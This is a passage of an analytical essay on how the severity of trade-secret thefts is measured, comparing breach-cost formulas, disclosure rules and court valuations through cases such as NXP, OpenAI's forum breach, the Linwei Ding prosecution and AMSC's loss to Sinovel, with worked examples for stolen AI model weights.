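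Fines are an uneven measure even for personal data. Justin Theriot and Benjamin Gowan of RiskLens, which sold software for measuring cyber risk, studied them using an earlier version of the database Cyentia uses. In *Does Decomposing Losses Improve Our Understanding of the Financial Impact of Data Breaches?* (2023), they found that fines and court judgments were 95% less likely in North America than in the European Union, but 2.75 times as large when they occurred. Breaches of health data were twice as likely to lead to them as breaches of other personal data.

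Individual cases vary even more. The University of Rochester Medical Center paid the US health department $3 million over 537 patients' records, or about $5,600 per record. In Theriot and Gowan's accounting, Target paid no fines or judgments for the loss of 40 million card numbers, but it had $172 million in other costs from dealing with the people and banks affected. Ranking the two incidents by fines would make the hospital's seem worse.

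### A category for competitive advantage

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money, does have a category for the missing loss. It divides the severity of an incident into six forms of loss: productivity, response, replacement, competitive advantage, fines and judgments, and reputation. An analyst would count the sales a company loses because a rival has its designs under competitive advantage.

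FAIR therefore leaves out no form of loss in principle, but putting numbers on the losses is difficult. Theriot and Gowan asked whether estimating each form of loss separately would work better than estimating the total. They assumed that lost productivity and replacement costs don't arise when a thief only copies data. They then ruled out reputation and competitive advantage as "much more complex and potentially impossible to estimate", citing earlier work by Josephine Wolff and William Lehr on the theft of confidential strategic information.

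That left two of the six forms. Theriot and Gowan split response costs into primary ones, which nearly every breach brings, and secondary ones, which arise from dealing with outsiders such as customers who sue. Their approach amounts to this:

*expected loss = primary response costs + (chance of secondary response costs × their size) + (chance of fines and judgments × their size)*

Anthem, an American health insurer, lost 82 million records in 2015. The breach cost it $412 million, made up of $281 million in primary response costs, $115 million in secondary response costs and $16 million in fines (4% of the total).

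For a company that loses only its own secrets, fines and lost business would usually be close to zero, because no customers would have a claim against it and no regulator would have a reason to fine it. Its response costs would be an investigation and some new security equipment.

Theriot and Gowan also removed incidents involving the loss of intellectual property. From 17,796 incidents, they kept 2,983 breaches of personal data, which they divided into health records, payment card data and other personal information. They disclosed these choices, which were sensible for a study of data breaches. But as a result, their detailed comparison of FAIR's categories with actual losses contains no evidence on competitive advantage. An analyst can still enter a figure for that category, but the study doesn't help determine whether it should be $1 million or $1 billion.

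### State attackers who do leave a large bill

Dollar measures can capture the damage from governments' attacks. Some of the largest losses ever recorded came from NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild much of its computer network and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

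The cost of NotPetya was easy to estimate because the attack stopped people working. Its victims knew within hours that something was wrong, and they could compare their sales with a normal week's. They also had to explain the losses to their shareholders, which made the figures public.

Espionage can also have high recorded costs if the spies take personal data. American insurance regulators concluded that the intruder at Anthem was probably working for a foreign government. Anthem's $412 million bill was so high because the files were about its customers, and the company had to notify them, provide credit monitoring and eventually pay a settlement.

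It is hard to say how much of the total recorded loss states caused. In Feedly's data for 2024, the groups linked to the most incidents at public bodies were GhostEmperor, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, all of which security researchers connect with China. But the filings and disclosures behind Cyentia's loss figures usually do not identify the attacker, as Cyentia points out, so the losses are hard to match to the groups in the news.

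These measures depend more on the type of attack than on who carries it out. If the hackers who shut down Merck's computers had quietly copied its drug research instead, its factories would have kept running and its staff would have had no lost week of sales to report. If Merck had discovered the copying, it might eventually have paid for an investigation.

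## Scoring the theft of a model and of a chip design

Suppose an AI company spends $300 million developing a model, and a spy copies the weights and nothing else, without anyone noticing. The company's service keeps running, no customer data leaks and nobody demands a ransom. The $300 million gives a sense of scale for the scores that follow, though it is the cost of developing the model, not the harm done by the theft.

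### From undefined to $840 billion

With no personal records to count, Jacobs's formula has no answer. An analyst who has to enter something might count the model as one record, which IBM's definition allows. The formula then gives:

*cost = $2,165 × 1^0.76 = $2,165*

One raised to any power is one, so the result is the constant at the front of the formula. Jacobs got that constant by fitting a curve to much larger leaks of personal data. The newer coefficients that Lopez and Thomas report give about $14,600, which is nearly seven times as much and just as arbitrary.

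The analyst could also count every weight as a record, which IBM's definition doesn't rule out. For a model with 200 billion weights, Jacobs's formula then gives a loss of about $840 billion, though Jacobs never offered the formula for this purpose.

A straight line seems to do better. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* gives one for Ponemon's 2014 data:

*cost = $2,862,000 + $103 × records*

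For a theft of no records, the line gives a cost of $2.9 million. This is its estimate of what victims of personal-data breaches pay regardless of size. It would be the same if the spy had copied something worthless, although it is large enough to look like the cost of a serious incident. The line also explains only 24% of the variation in cost among the breaches it was meant for.

Counted as one record of intellectual property, the theft costs $178 at IBM's 2025 price, but it would be too small for IBM's averages. Even the 2026 edition of IBM's report included no breach of fewer than 2,590 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026).

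The company's response costs are zero until it discovers the theft, when it might pay investigators and lawyers $1 million. On this measure, a company that gets better at detecting spies will seem to suffer worse thefts, because it will pay for more investigations. Fines are unlikely, since the theft involves no personal data.

### Adding 10,000 names

Now suppose that the spy also copies a staff list with the names and home addresses of 10,000 employees. Jacobs's formula gives:

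*cost = $2,165 × 10,000^0.76 ≈ $2.4 million*

This is roughly 1,100 times the score for the model counted as one record, but the strategic loss has hardly changed. A foreign intelligence service might use the list to choose engineers to bribe, but it already has what those engineers built.

The table compares the two versions of the theft. It uses an assumed cost of $20 a person for writing to the employees and paying for credit monitoring, and IBM's 2025 figure of $168 per employee record.

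| Measure | Weights only | Weights and staff list |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records | 0 | 10,000 |
| Jacobs's formula, not counting the model | undefined | $2.4 million |
| Jacobs's formula, model as one record | $2,165 | $2.4 million |
| Newer coefficients, model as one record | $14,600 | $2.8 million |
| Straight line, not counting the model | $2.9 million | $3.9 million |
| IBM's prices per record, model as one record | $178 | $1.7 million |
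| IBM's survey | too small to include | large enough to include |
| Response costs before discovery | $0 | $0 |
| Response costs after discovery (assumed) | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Fines | unlikely | possible |
| Development cost, for scale | $300 million | $300 million |

A chip design that cost $300 million to develop would get the same scores, since none of the measures depends on what the files are for.

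Jacobs's formula would reach $300 million only if the thief took about 5.8 million people's records. A security manager whose budget depended on these scores would therefore protect the staff list rather than the weights. In IBM's 2024 edition, an employee's record cost $189 and a record of intellectual property $173, so stealing one employee's name and address would have scored higher than stealing the weights.

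Response costs are the least misleading of these measures because the theft did cause the investigator's bill, and because they rise by only a fifth when the staff list is added. But the investigator would charge about the same if the spy had copied an obsolete model.

### An estimate that includes future losses

The consultancy Deloitte tried to count everything that an invented $40 billion technology company, Thing to Thing, would lose from a theft of its designs. In the scenario, foreign government hackers steal designs behind 15 of the company's 30 lines of network devices, six months before it launches a new product. Deloitte lists 14 kinds of cost that a cyberattack can cause. Some, such as notifying customers, do not apply here, but the rest still add up to $3.2 billion.

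Only $150 million of that is the value of the stolen designs. More than $1.6 billion comes from losing a government contract, and the rest includes disruption, higher insurance premiums and damage to the brand. Much of the loss occurs because people learn of the theft. The government cancels its contract and other customers take some of their business elsewhere because they no longer trust the company's security. If the theft had stayed secret, the hackers would have had the same designs and the company would have kept the contract.

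The $150 million is also hard to check. Deloitte bases it on the royalties a company might charge for the designs, at 2.5% of sales. The affected products bring in a quarter of revenue. If the $40 billion is yearly revenue, as Deloitte's other figures suggest, the royalties would be $250 million a year. Five years of these royalties, discounted at Deloitte's rate of 12% a year, would be worth about $900 million today. Deloitte apparently assumes that the theft destroys about a sixth of this value, but it doesn't explain why.

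Deloitte's example shows that an estimate can go far beyond the investigator's bill if it relies on assumptions about the future. Those assumptions then determine the result, and the company making them usually doesn't know who has its designs.

### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and copied details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed this in a story that The Star also ran, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the incident, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so this theft was much smaller than the invented one.

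OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The two people said this was because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives were in effect using the record count to decide whom to tell. OpenAI also had no stock-market investors to inform, because its shares were not publicly traded.

The executives also saw no threat to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no ties to any foreign state. This is a better kind of reason because it concerns what the thief could do with the information. But an individual can sell or pass on what they steal, and OpenAI did not inform the FBI, which was better placed to look for such ties.

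Some employees drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on the safety of future AI, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, but said that the concerns he had raised were not the reason and that it disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. The forum leak is evidence of weak security, but it doesn't establish how much the leaked information was worth.

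Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival AI developer Anthropic, gave the Times a reason to think that even a much larger theft might do little harm. Asked whether it could be hugely harmful to society if someone else had Anthropic's latest technology, she answered, "No, probably not." She said it might help a bad actor later, but called this speculative. Her answer was about the models of mid-2024. Even if she was right about those, the theft of a later model could be hugely harmful, and the count of lost records would be zero in both cases.

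### Two years inside NXP

NXP is a large Dutch chipmaker that sells mainly to makers of cars, industrial equipment, phones and communication networks. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera, a hacking group that researchers link to China, had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. Van Gerven writes in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that the group took large amounts of sensitive data, but that it is unclear which designs and software that included.

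NXP learned of the intrusion through an attack on an airline. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company* reports that in September 2019 the same group broke into the reservation systems of Transavia, a KLM subsidiary. Investigators from the security company Fox-IT then noticed connections coming from NXP's network. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that the NXP intrusion would otherwise have gone undetected. If it had, NXP would still have spent nothing on responding to it.

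The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists the theft in its public record of state-sponsored cyber incidents. The entry, *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), classifies it as espionage and reports that the hackers monitored employees' communications, but gives no loss figure. An analyst including the theft in a study of severity would have to leave the amount blank or make one up.

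### What "not material" means

NXP must tell investors about material facts because its shares trade in the United States. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule that requires companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule came too late to apply to the NXP intrusion, but NXP mentioned the intrusion in its annual reports.

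In its annual report for 2019, published weeks after the discovery, NXP told investors that it had become aware in January 2020 of "a compromise of certain of our systems". It did not believe that this had caused any material damage, but it was still working out what kind of data was affected and how much. A year later, NXP no longer mentioned a continuing investigation and stated outright that there had been no material damage. Neither account mentions chip designs or that the hackers had been in the network for two years. In February 2026, NXP (2026) reported that no cyber incident to date had materially affected its strategy, results or financial condition.

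All of these statements could be true even if the theft did great harm. Materiality concerns what matters to investors in one company, so harm to other people counts only if it eventually affects that company. It also depends on the company's size. Thing to Thing's $150 million of stolen designs would be about 0.4% of its yearly revenue and 3% of its operating profit, so its executives could argue in good faith that this was not material, even though the same loss would put a start-up out of business.

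When the SEC adopted its 2023 rule, it told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, as well as financial losses, when judging whether a theft is material. In principle, the test covers the main loss from espionage. But the company makes the judgement itself, usually before any rival has had time to use the designs, and it avoids some bad publicity if it decides the theft is immaterial.

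Materiality is therefore a threshold for disclosure and a poor measure of severity. A loss described as "not material" could be zero or many millions of dollars, and a dataset built from companies' disclosures will tend to miss it either way.

### Why a low score may be right

TechRadar's *Chinese hackers sneakily stole secrets from Dutch chip company* reports that NXP confirmed the hackers had taken intellectual property but was not very worried that they would replicate its chips. NXP's argument has merit because a chip design is written for a particular manufacturing process. A thief without that process has to adapt the design to another factory, which can take much of the skill needed to design a chip.

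NXP's annual reports support the argument, although the company wrote them to warn investors about other risks. NXP describes manufacturing processes so complex that it has had difficulties with them, even with its own factories and engineers. It also describes short product lifetimes and steep falls in the price of older chips. By the time a thief had learned to make a copied chip, customers might have moved on to the next one. Carmakers also choose chip suppliers through long selection processes, and a newcomer with a copied chip would still have to win one.

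Long selection processes can also increase the damage from a theft, though the damage takes longer to appear. NXP warns that a supplier that fails to win a place in a new car design can lose access to that customer for several years. If a rival used NXP's designs to win such a place in 2022, NXP could lose sales for most of the decade and might never learn why.

A thief can also use a design without making the chip. In Deloitte's scenario, the hackers might search the stolen designs for flaws and attack the devices that contain them, which takes skill but no factory. IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant* reports that Chimera also hit seven Taiwanese chip companies, which suggests that it wanted chip technology in particular. That doesn't show it could use the designs, though, and evidence from the Cold War bears on how often thieves manage to use what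 they steal.

In AI, the argument that thieves lack the skill to use what they steal is strong for a theft like the one from OpenAI's forum, because someone who reads engineers' discussions still needs the data, computing power and expertise to train a model. It is much weaker for stolen weights, which a thief can run without training anything.

A score near zero can be far too low for deciding how much to spend on security, even when the stolen secret will probably turn out to be useless. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a thief can do nothing with a secret and a 10% chance that the theft does $300 million of harm. The most likely loss is zero, but the average loss is $30 million. The average would be $2,165 only if the chance of the $300 million loss were about one in 139,000. NXP had good reasons to be optimistic, but nothing it has published would justify that much confidence.

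### Evidence that could settle it

NXP has not published a list of what the hackers took, though its investigators may know if enough network logs survived. This is the most useful missing information about the case, because a complete set of files for a current chip would be worth far more than old drawings or parts of several designs.

Rival products could also provide evidence. Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph its circuits and compare them with the original. Two teams working independently would rarely make the same arbitrary choices, let alone the same mistakes, so a close match would be strong evidence of copying. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the theft did no harm, because a rival can learn from a design without reproducing it.

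Stolen models are harder to identify from the outside. A thief can run one privately without showing it to anyone. If the thief offers it to customers, researchers can check whether its answers share the original's peculiarities, but a model can also acquire those through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. Comparing the weights would be much more conclusive, but the thief would have to publish them or an investigator would have to seize them.

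If NXP knows which designs the hackers reached, it could also compare sales of those product lines with sales of similar, unexposed ones, before and after the theft. It could check whether it lost more contracts or had to cut prices faster on the exposed lines, and whether the rivals that won those contracts had not been competitive before. More than six years have passed since the discovery, long enough for many such losses to appear. If the exposed lines did no worse than the others and no rival chip resembles them, NXP was probably right that the commercial harm was small. If they did worse, the theft may have cost NXP a large sum, but not one large enough to count as material for a company of its size.

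## Development cost as the measure: how courts value stolen secrets

NXP could call its loss "not material" without giving a figure, but a court needs one to sentence a thief or award damages. One measure is what the stolen secret cost to develop. It works even if the thief took no personal data and interrupted no business, and the owner can usually find the amount in its accounts.

US courts value stolen secrets mostly in trade-secret cases. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and chip designs can qualify.

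### Lost profit, unjust gain and royalty

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue thieves in US federal courts. A court can award the owner's actual loss, usually the profit the owner would have made if the thief had not competed with it, plus any unjust gain to the thief not already counted in that loss. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty, the fee the two sides would have agreed on if the thief had asked for a licence.

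The unjust gain can be the profit the thief made by using the secret, or the development cost the thief avoided by not having to produce the information independently. The thief has no spending records for research it never did, so expert witnesses usually estimate the avoided cost by starting from what the owner spent.

A royalty is a suitable measure of damages for businesses that license their technology. It makes little sense when a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model, because the developer would not have sold the service a licence at any price.

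Criminal law uses development cost too. A court can fine an organisation that steals trade secrets up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret to that organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research and design costs the organisation avoided.

### When saved research counts as a gain

American courts disagree about when the owner of a secret can collect the development cost that a defendant avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the owner was TriZetto, which makes software that health insurers use to run their business. Syntel, a contractor, had helped TriZetto's customers with the software and then used TriZetto's secrets to compete for the same work. A jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million, the development cost Syntel had supposedly avoided, although TriZetto's lost profits were only about $8.5 million.

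The federal appeals court in New York threw out the $285 million award. TriZetto still had its software and could still sell it, and a court order had stopped Syntel from using the secrets. Since the theft had not reduced the value of the secrets to TriZetto, the court saw no harm beyond the lost profits. It left open whether courts could award avoided costs when a theft does reduce a secret's value.

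The appeals court in Chicago had been more generous in *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020). Employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services had downloaded thousands of documents about Epic's hospital software, and Tata used them to compare Epic's product with its own. Epic could not show that it had lost any customers as a result, but the court upheld $140 million in compensation for the research that Tata had avoided doing.

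There is a good argument for both decisions. If courts counted only lost profits, a thief caught before selling anything would owe almost nothing, so stealing would carry little financial risk. But an award based on development cost would have paid TriZetto more than 33 times what it lost, for a product it still owned.

The New York court's reasoning depends on the order that stopped Syntel from using TriZetto's secrets. No American judge can make a foreign intelligence service delete a stolen chip design, or check that it has done so. When a state steals a secret, there is much less reason to assume that the secret has kept its value than there was in TriZetto's case.

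*Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) raised the problem of double counting. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired Motorola engineers who brought thousands of confidential documents with them, and it sold radios based on Motorola's designs for years. For the theft of trade secrets, the jury awarded $135.8 million of Hytera's profits and $73.6 million in avoided research costs. The trial judge removed the $73.6 million because Hytera's profits already included the money it had saved by not paying for the research.

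Hytera also had to pay $271.6 million in punitive damages, twice the remaining compensation, and the Chicago appeals court upheld both sums in 2024. Only a third of the $407.4 million that Hytera owed for stealing trade secrets was an estimate of Hytera's gains or Motorola's losses, so severity figures taken from court judgments should exclude punitive damages.

### How "loss" lengthens a sentence

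In criminal cases, the loss figure affects how long the thief spends in prison. Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines, and section 2B1.1, which covers theft and fraud, defines loss as the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Actual loss is the financial harm that resulted and that the offender could reasonably have foreseen. Intended loss is the financial harm that the offender purposely tried to cause, even if it was unlikely or impossible.

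Until November 2024 the intended-loss rule appeared only in the commentary to the guidelines. A federal appeals court had decided in 2022 that the word "loss" in the guideline itself covered only actual loss, so the US Sentencing Commission moved the rule into the main text. A judge can use the thief's gain instead of the loss, but only if there was a loss and nobody can reasonably determine its size.

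The commentary lists factors a judge may consider when estimating a loss. For trade secrets, these include the cost of developing the information and the fall in its value because of the crime. The two can produce very different estimates. If a spy copies a model that cost $300 million to develop and never uses it, the loss is $300 million by the first measure and may be zero by the second.

The choice between them can change the recommended prison sentence by more than a decade. The table shows the recommended range, based on loss alone, for a first offender convicted of stealing trade secrets. It uses the loss table in force when a judge sentenced the former Google engineer Linwei Ding in September 2026.

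| Loss the judge accepts | Recommended sentence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 6 months |
| $189,000 | 21 to 27 months |
| $10 million | 63 to 78 months |
| $300 million | 151 to 188 months |

*United States v. Pu* (2016) shows how development cost can fail as a measure of intended loss. Yihao Pu, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel, copied files on its high-speed trading methods, used them to trade on his own account and lost about $40,000. The trial judge treated the development cost, about $12 million, as the loss Pu intended. The appeals court in Chicago sent the case back because nothing showed that he had meant to cost his employers that much. He had hoped to make money, and he could have done so without causing them that loss.

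### The Google documents

In the Ding case, a court faced all of these questions in connection with AI. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022 to the spring of 2023, he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that the government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. A Google security manager testified that this cutting and pasting removed the information identifying the text as Google's, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

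While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google told the FBI, and agents broke down his front door early on January 6, 2024, according to The Wire China.

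The trial in January 2026 concerned 105 of the documents. Prosecutors sorted them into seven categories of trade secret, all about how Google designs, builds and connects the chips it uses for AI. These included its Tensor Processing Units, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data between them. Ding had taken descriptions of the machinery for training and running models, but not the weights of any model. Anyone who wanted to use the descriptions would still have had to build the machinery.

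*Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a prosecutor told the jury the documents would let Ding, the engineer, "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build. This is a very loose avoided-cost argument, because "huge parts" could mean a third of the work or nearly all of it, and "millions of dollars" could describe a small project or a very large one.

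An expert for the defence testified that the documents had minimal value to competitors and that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them. Ding's lawyers added that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents. The patents bear directly on severity, because competitors could already read the information in them. Employee access mostly concerns whether Google took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, since a document that many employees can open can still be valuable to a rival.

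The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category. To convict him on a theft count, the jury had to find that the category contained a trade secret, and therefore that the information had some value, but it did not have to decide how much. When the Justice Department announced the verdict, it described the technology as among the most advanced in the world but gave no dollar value.

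### The acquittal on espionage

A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria was not convinced that the government had proved this about Ding. At a hearing in June 2026, he noted that the evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023, but the thefts presented to the jury ended in April. He found it very hard to infer what Ding had wanted in April from what he did in the autumn.

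In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In an earlier order quoted by MLex, a legal news service, he found overwhelming evidence that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

The acquittal removed the espionage counts, which carried the longest sentences. According to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, each carried up to 15 years in prison, compared with up to 10 for each theft count. But the acquittal did not change what Ding had copied. A file is equally useful to a foreign laboratory whether the person who took it was working for a government or hoping to get rich, so the number of espionage convictions is a poor guide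 to the severity of a theft.

*Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (The Next Web) predicted that Ding's sentence would depend in practice on the value of what he took and whether he meant to use it commercially.

### What Google lost

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution (payment to the victim). They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show that Ding intended to cause one. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they cited the judge's earlier finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. They calculated a recommended sentence of zero to six months, the same as in the first row of the table above.

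The prosecutors relied on intended loss, which was their best option because Google still had its documents and data centres and had lost no customers to a product based on them. But they had to show that Ding had purposely tried to cost Google money. Ding told investors in China that he could copy Google's supercomputer, so he clearly hoped to profit. It is harder to say whether he also hoped Google would earn less, and, as in Pu's case, the development cost doesn't show that.

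On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Miller writes for a specialist legal service and attributes the terms of the sentence to the judge, so the lower figure is a little more likely.

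The length of the sentence is not enough to infer what loss the judge accepted, because federal judges must consider the guidelines but may depart from them. Ding's Chinese citizenship may also have affected the sentence, since under US immigration law a theft sentence of a year or more can have much harsher consequences for a foreigner than a sentence one day short of a year.

The restitution most likely covers Google's expenses in helping the FBI and the prosecutors. Federal restitution compensates victims for what they lost or spent, so it cannot include the thief's gain. Google had no missing property to replace, and the defence maintained that it had lost no money, but its employees had to gather evidence and testify. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that victims can recover the expenses of taking part in a government investigation or a criminal case, but not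 those of a private investigation they start themselves. If the $189,000 was for helping the government, it is an even narrower measure than the response costs in breach surveys.

The $189,000 figure in the Ding case would also be unsuitable as an estimate of loss under the guidelines, which exclude what a victim spends mainly on helping the government prosecute. A dataset that listed it as the loss would be recording what the trial cost Google.

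Other cases show the same gap between restitution and anything like severity:

| Offender | What he took | Loss figure | Restitution | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | Google's plans for self-driving cars | up to $1.5 million, admitted | $756,499 | 18 months |
| Chenguang Gong | designs for detecting missiles | more than $3.5 million, intended | $77,408 | 46 months |
| Linwei Ding | documents on AI chips and supercomputers | disputed | about $189,000 | 12 months less a day |

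Levandowski's figures come from his plea agreement and the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, and Gong's come from his plea agreement and the department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong had copied technology that the US government uses to detect nuclear launches and track hypersonic missiles. His crime resulted in the longest prison term of the three, despite having the lowest restitution.

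Prosecutors and defence lawyers often negotiate loss figures as part of a guilty plea, so these figures are not independent measurements either. The *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025) that Liming Li's lawyers filed in a California case gives the loss as approximately $206,582.29, a figure both sides had agreed on. Calculating the loss to the cent suggests that someone added up real invoices, but it does not make the total any more likely to equal the harm.

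### A "significant" theft

The State Department judged the theft very differently from the sentencing court. On October 19, 2026, seven weeks after the sentencing, it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), they were Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds.

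The sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It applies to foreigners who take part in or benefit from "significant theft" of American trade secrets, if the theft has contributed, or is reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes the law's first use, against a network around a Russian broker of hacking tools.

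The law sets no minimum dollar loss. Officials can consider harm that has not happened yet and harm that would fall on people other than Google. The restitution leaves out both. In that respect, the test is closer to measuring strategic loss than anything the court used.

The standard for the designation is also much easier to meet. Officials did not have to prove their case to a jury, and the government had reasons to act that had little to do with the 105 documents, such as deterring other engineers and investors. The State Department's spokesman said that thefts of sensitive technology cost American industries billions of dollars a year, but that figure covers all such thefts and does not show Ding's share. The designation shows that officials considered the theft important, but not that Zhisuan could have built a supercomputer. The judge who heard the evidence doubted that Zhisuan could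 have built anything.

Chhabria's doubts and the sanctions are compatible. A theft can cause no loss because the thief is incompetent, yet still expose information that would be dangerous if someone more capable got it. The main uncertainty is how likely that was. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. That may be true, but Ding had them in a cloud account for more than a year.

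Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If he wins outright, he will no longer owe the restitution. A severity dataset based on court records would then change its entry from $189,000 to zero, although the documents would be the same.

### Five figures for one theft of source code

American Superconductor (AMSC) suffered far more visible damage. The Massachusetts company made electronics and software that control wind turbines, and most of its revenue came from one customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an AMSC engineer in Austria, who copied the source code for the control software from a computer in Wisconsin. With the code, Sinovel could run its turbines without paying AMSC.

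A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, and the judge sentenced it that July. The case produced at least five figures:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fall in the value of AMSC's shares | more than $1 billion |
| Goods and services Sinovel had agreed to buy | more than $800 million |
| AMSC's loss, as the court found it | more than $550 million |
| Restitution to AMSC | $57.5 million |
| Fine | $1.5 million |

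The largest figure is more than 600 times the smallest. The fine was meant to punish Sinovel, not to measure the harm. The restitution followed a settlement in which the companies also resolved their other disputes and AMSC licensed some of its technology to Sinovel, so the amount partly reflected those terms. Sinovel was in financial trouble by then, and AMSC may have preferred $57.5 million to a much larger sum that it would never collect.

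The fall in a company's share price is one possible measure of how severe a theft was. Investors try to estimate all of a company's future profits, so in principle the price reflects sales the company will lose years later because of the theft. Analysts usually compare how the shares and the wider market moved just after the news, and multiply the difference by the company's market value.

But AMSC's shares lost about 40% of their value in a single day in April 2011, after the company announced that Sinovel was refusing deliveries. AMSC did not discover the theft until June, so investors were reacting to the loss of its biggest customer, and some of their alarm came from how heavily AMSC had depended on it. The theft probably helped Sinovel to stop buying from AMSC, so it accounts for part of the billion-dollar loss, but no one can tell from the share price how large that part is.

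The method works even less well for a quiet theft from a large company. If investors never hear of the theft, it cannot affect the share price. Even if they do, a $300 million loss is only 0.01% of a $3 trillion company's value, and its shares move by far more than that on an ordinary morning. Like the materiality test, the share price also leaves out most harm to other people.

The court's figure of $550 million is the most useful of the five because AMSC had signed contracts with Sinovel, the company that stole from it, so the court could see what Sinovel had promised to buy and then did not. Google had no such contract with Zhisuan, and a company whose designs go to an unknown government will not have one either.

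### Which thieves save the development cost

When profits, contracts and share prices don't help to value a stolen secret, development cost is often the only figure left. Its main advantage is that it gives a value well above zero. In the earlier example, the theft of the AI company's weights would count as a $300 million loss, compared with $2,165 under the record-count formula. The figure also doesn't depend on when the company discovers the theft, and an auditor can check it.

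It equals the thief's gain only under particular conditions. Let *V* be what the secret is worth to the thief and *C* what the thief would have to spend to develop it. Without the theft, the thief would develop it only if *V* were greater than *C*, and would then be better off by *V − C*. With the theft, the thief gets *V* for almost nothing. The difference between the two outcomes is:

*thief's gain = the smaller of V and C*

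Here is what that means for the $300 million model, with invented values for *V*:

| Thief | Worth to the thief (*V*) | Thief's own development cost (*C*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that cannot run it | about zero | $300 million | about zero |
| Criminal gang | $5 million | $300 million | $5 million |
| Rival AI company | $1 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| Government that cannot get the chips to train it | $1 billion | more than it could ever pay | $1 billion |

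Development cost is the right measure only for the rival company. Zhisuan belongs in the first row, on the judge's view. In the last row, the owner's spending understates the thief's gain, because the thief could not have bought the same result for that money. The formula also leaves out time. The rival company would have had to wait for its own model, and having one now could be worth more than the $300 million.

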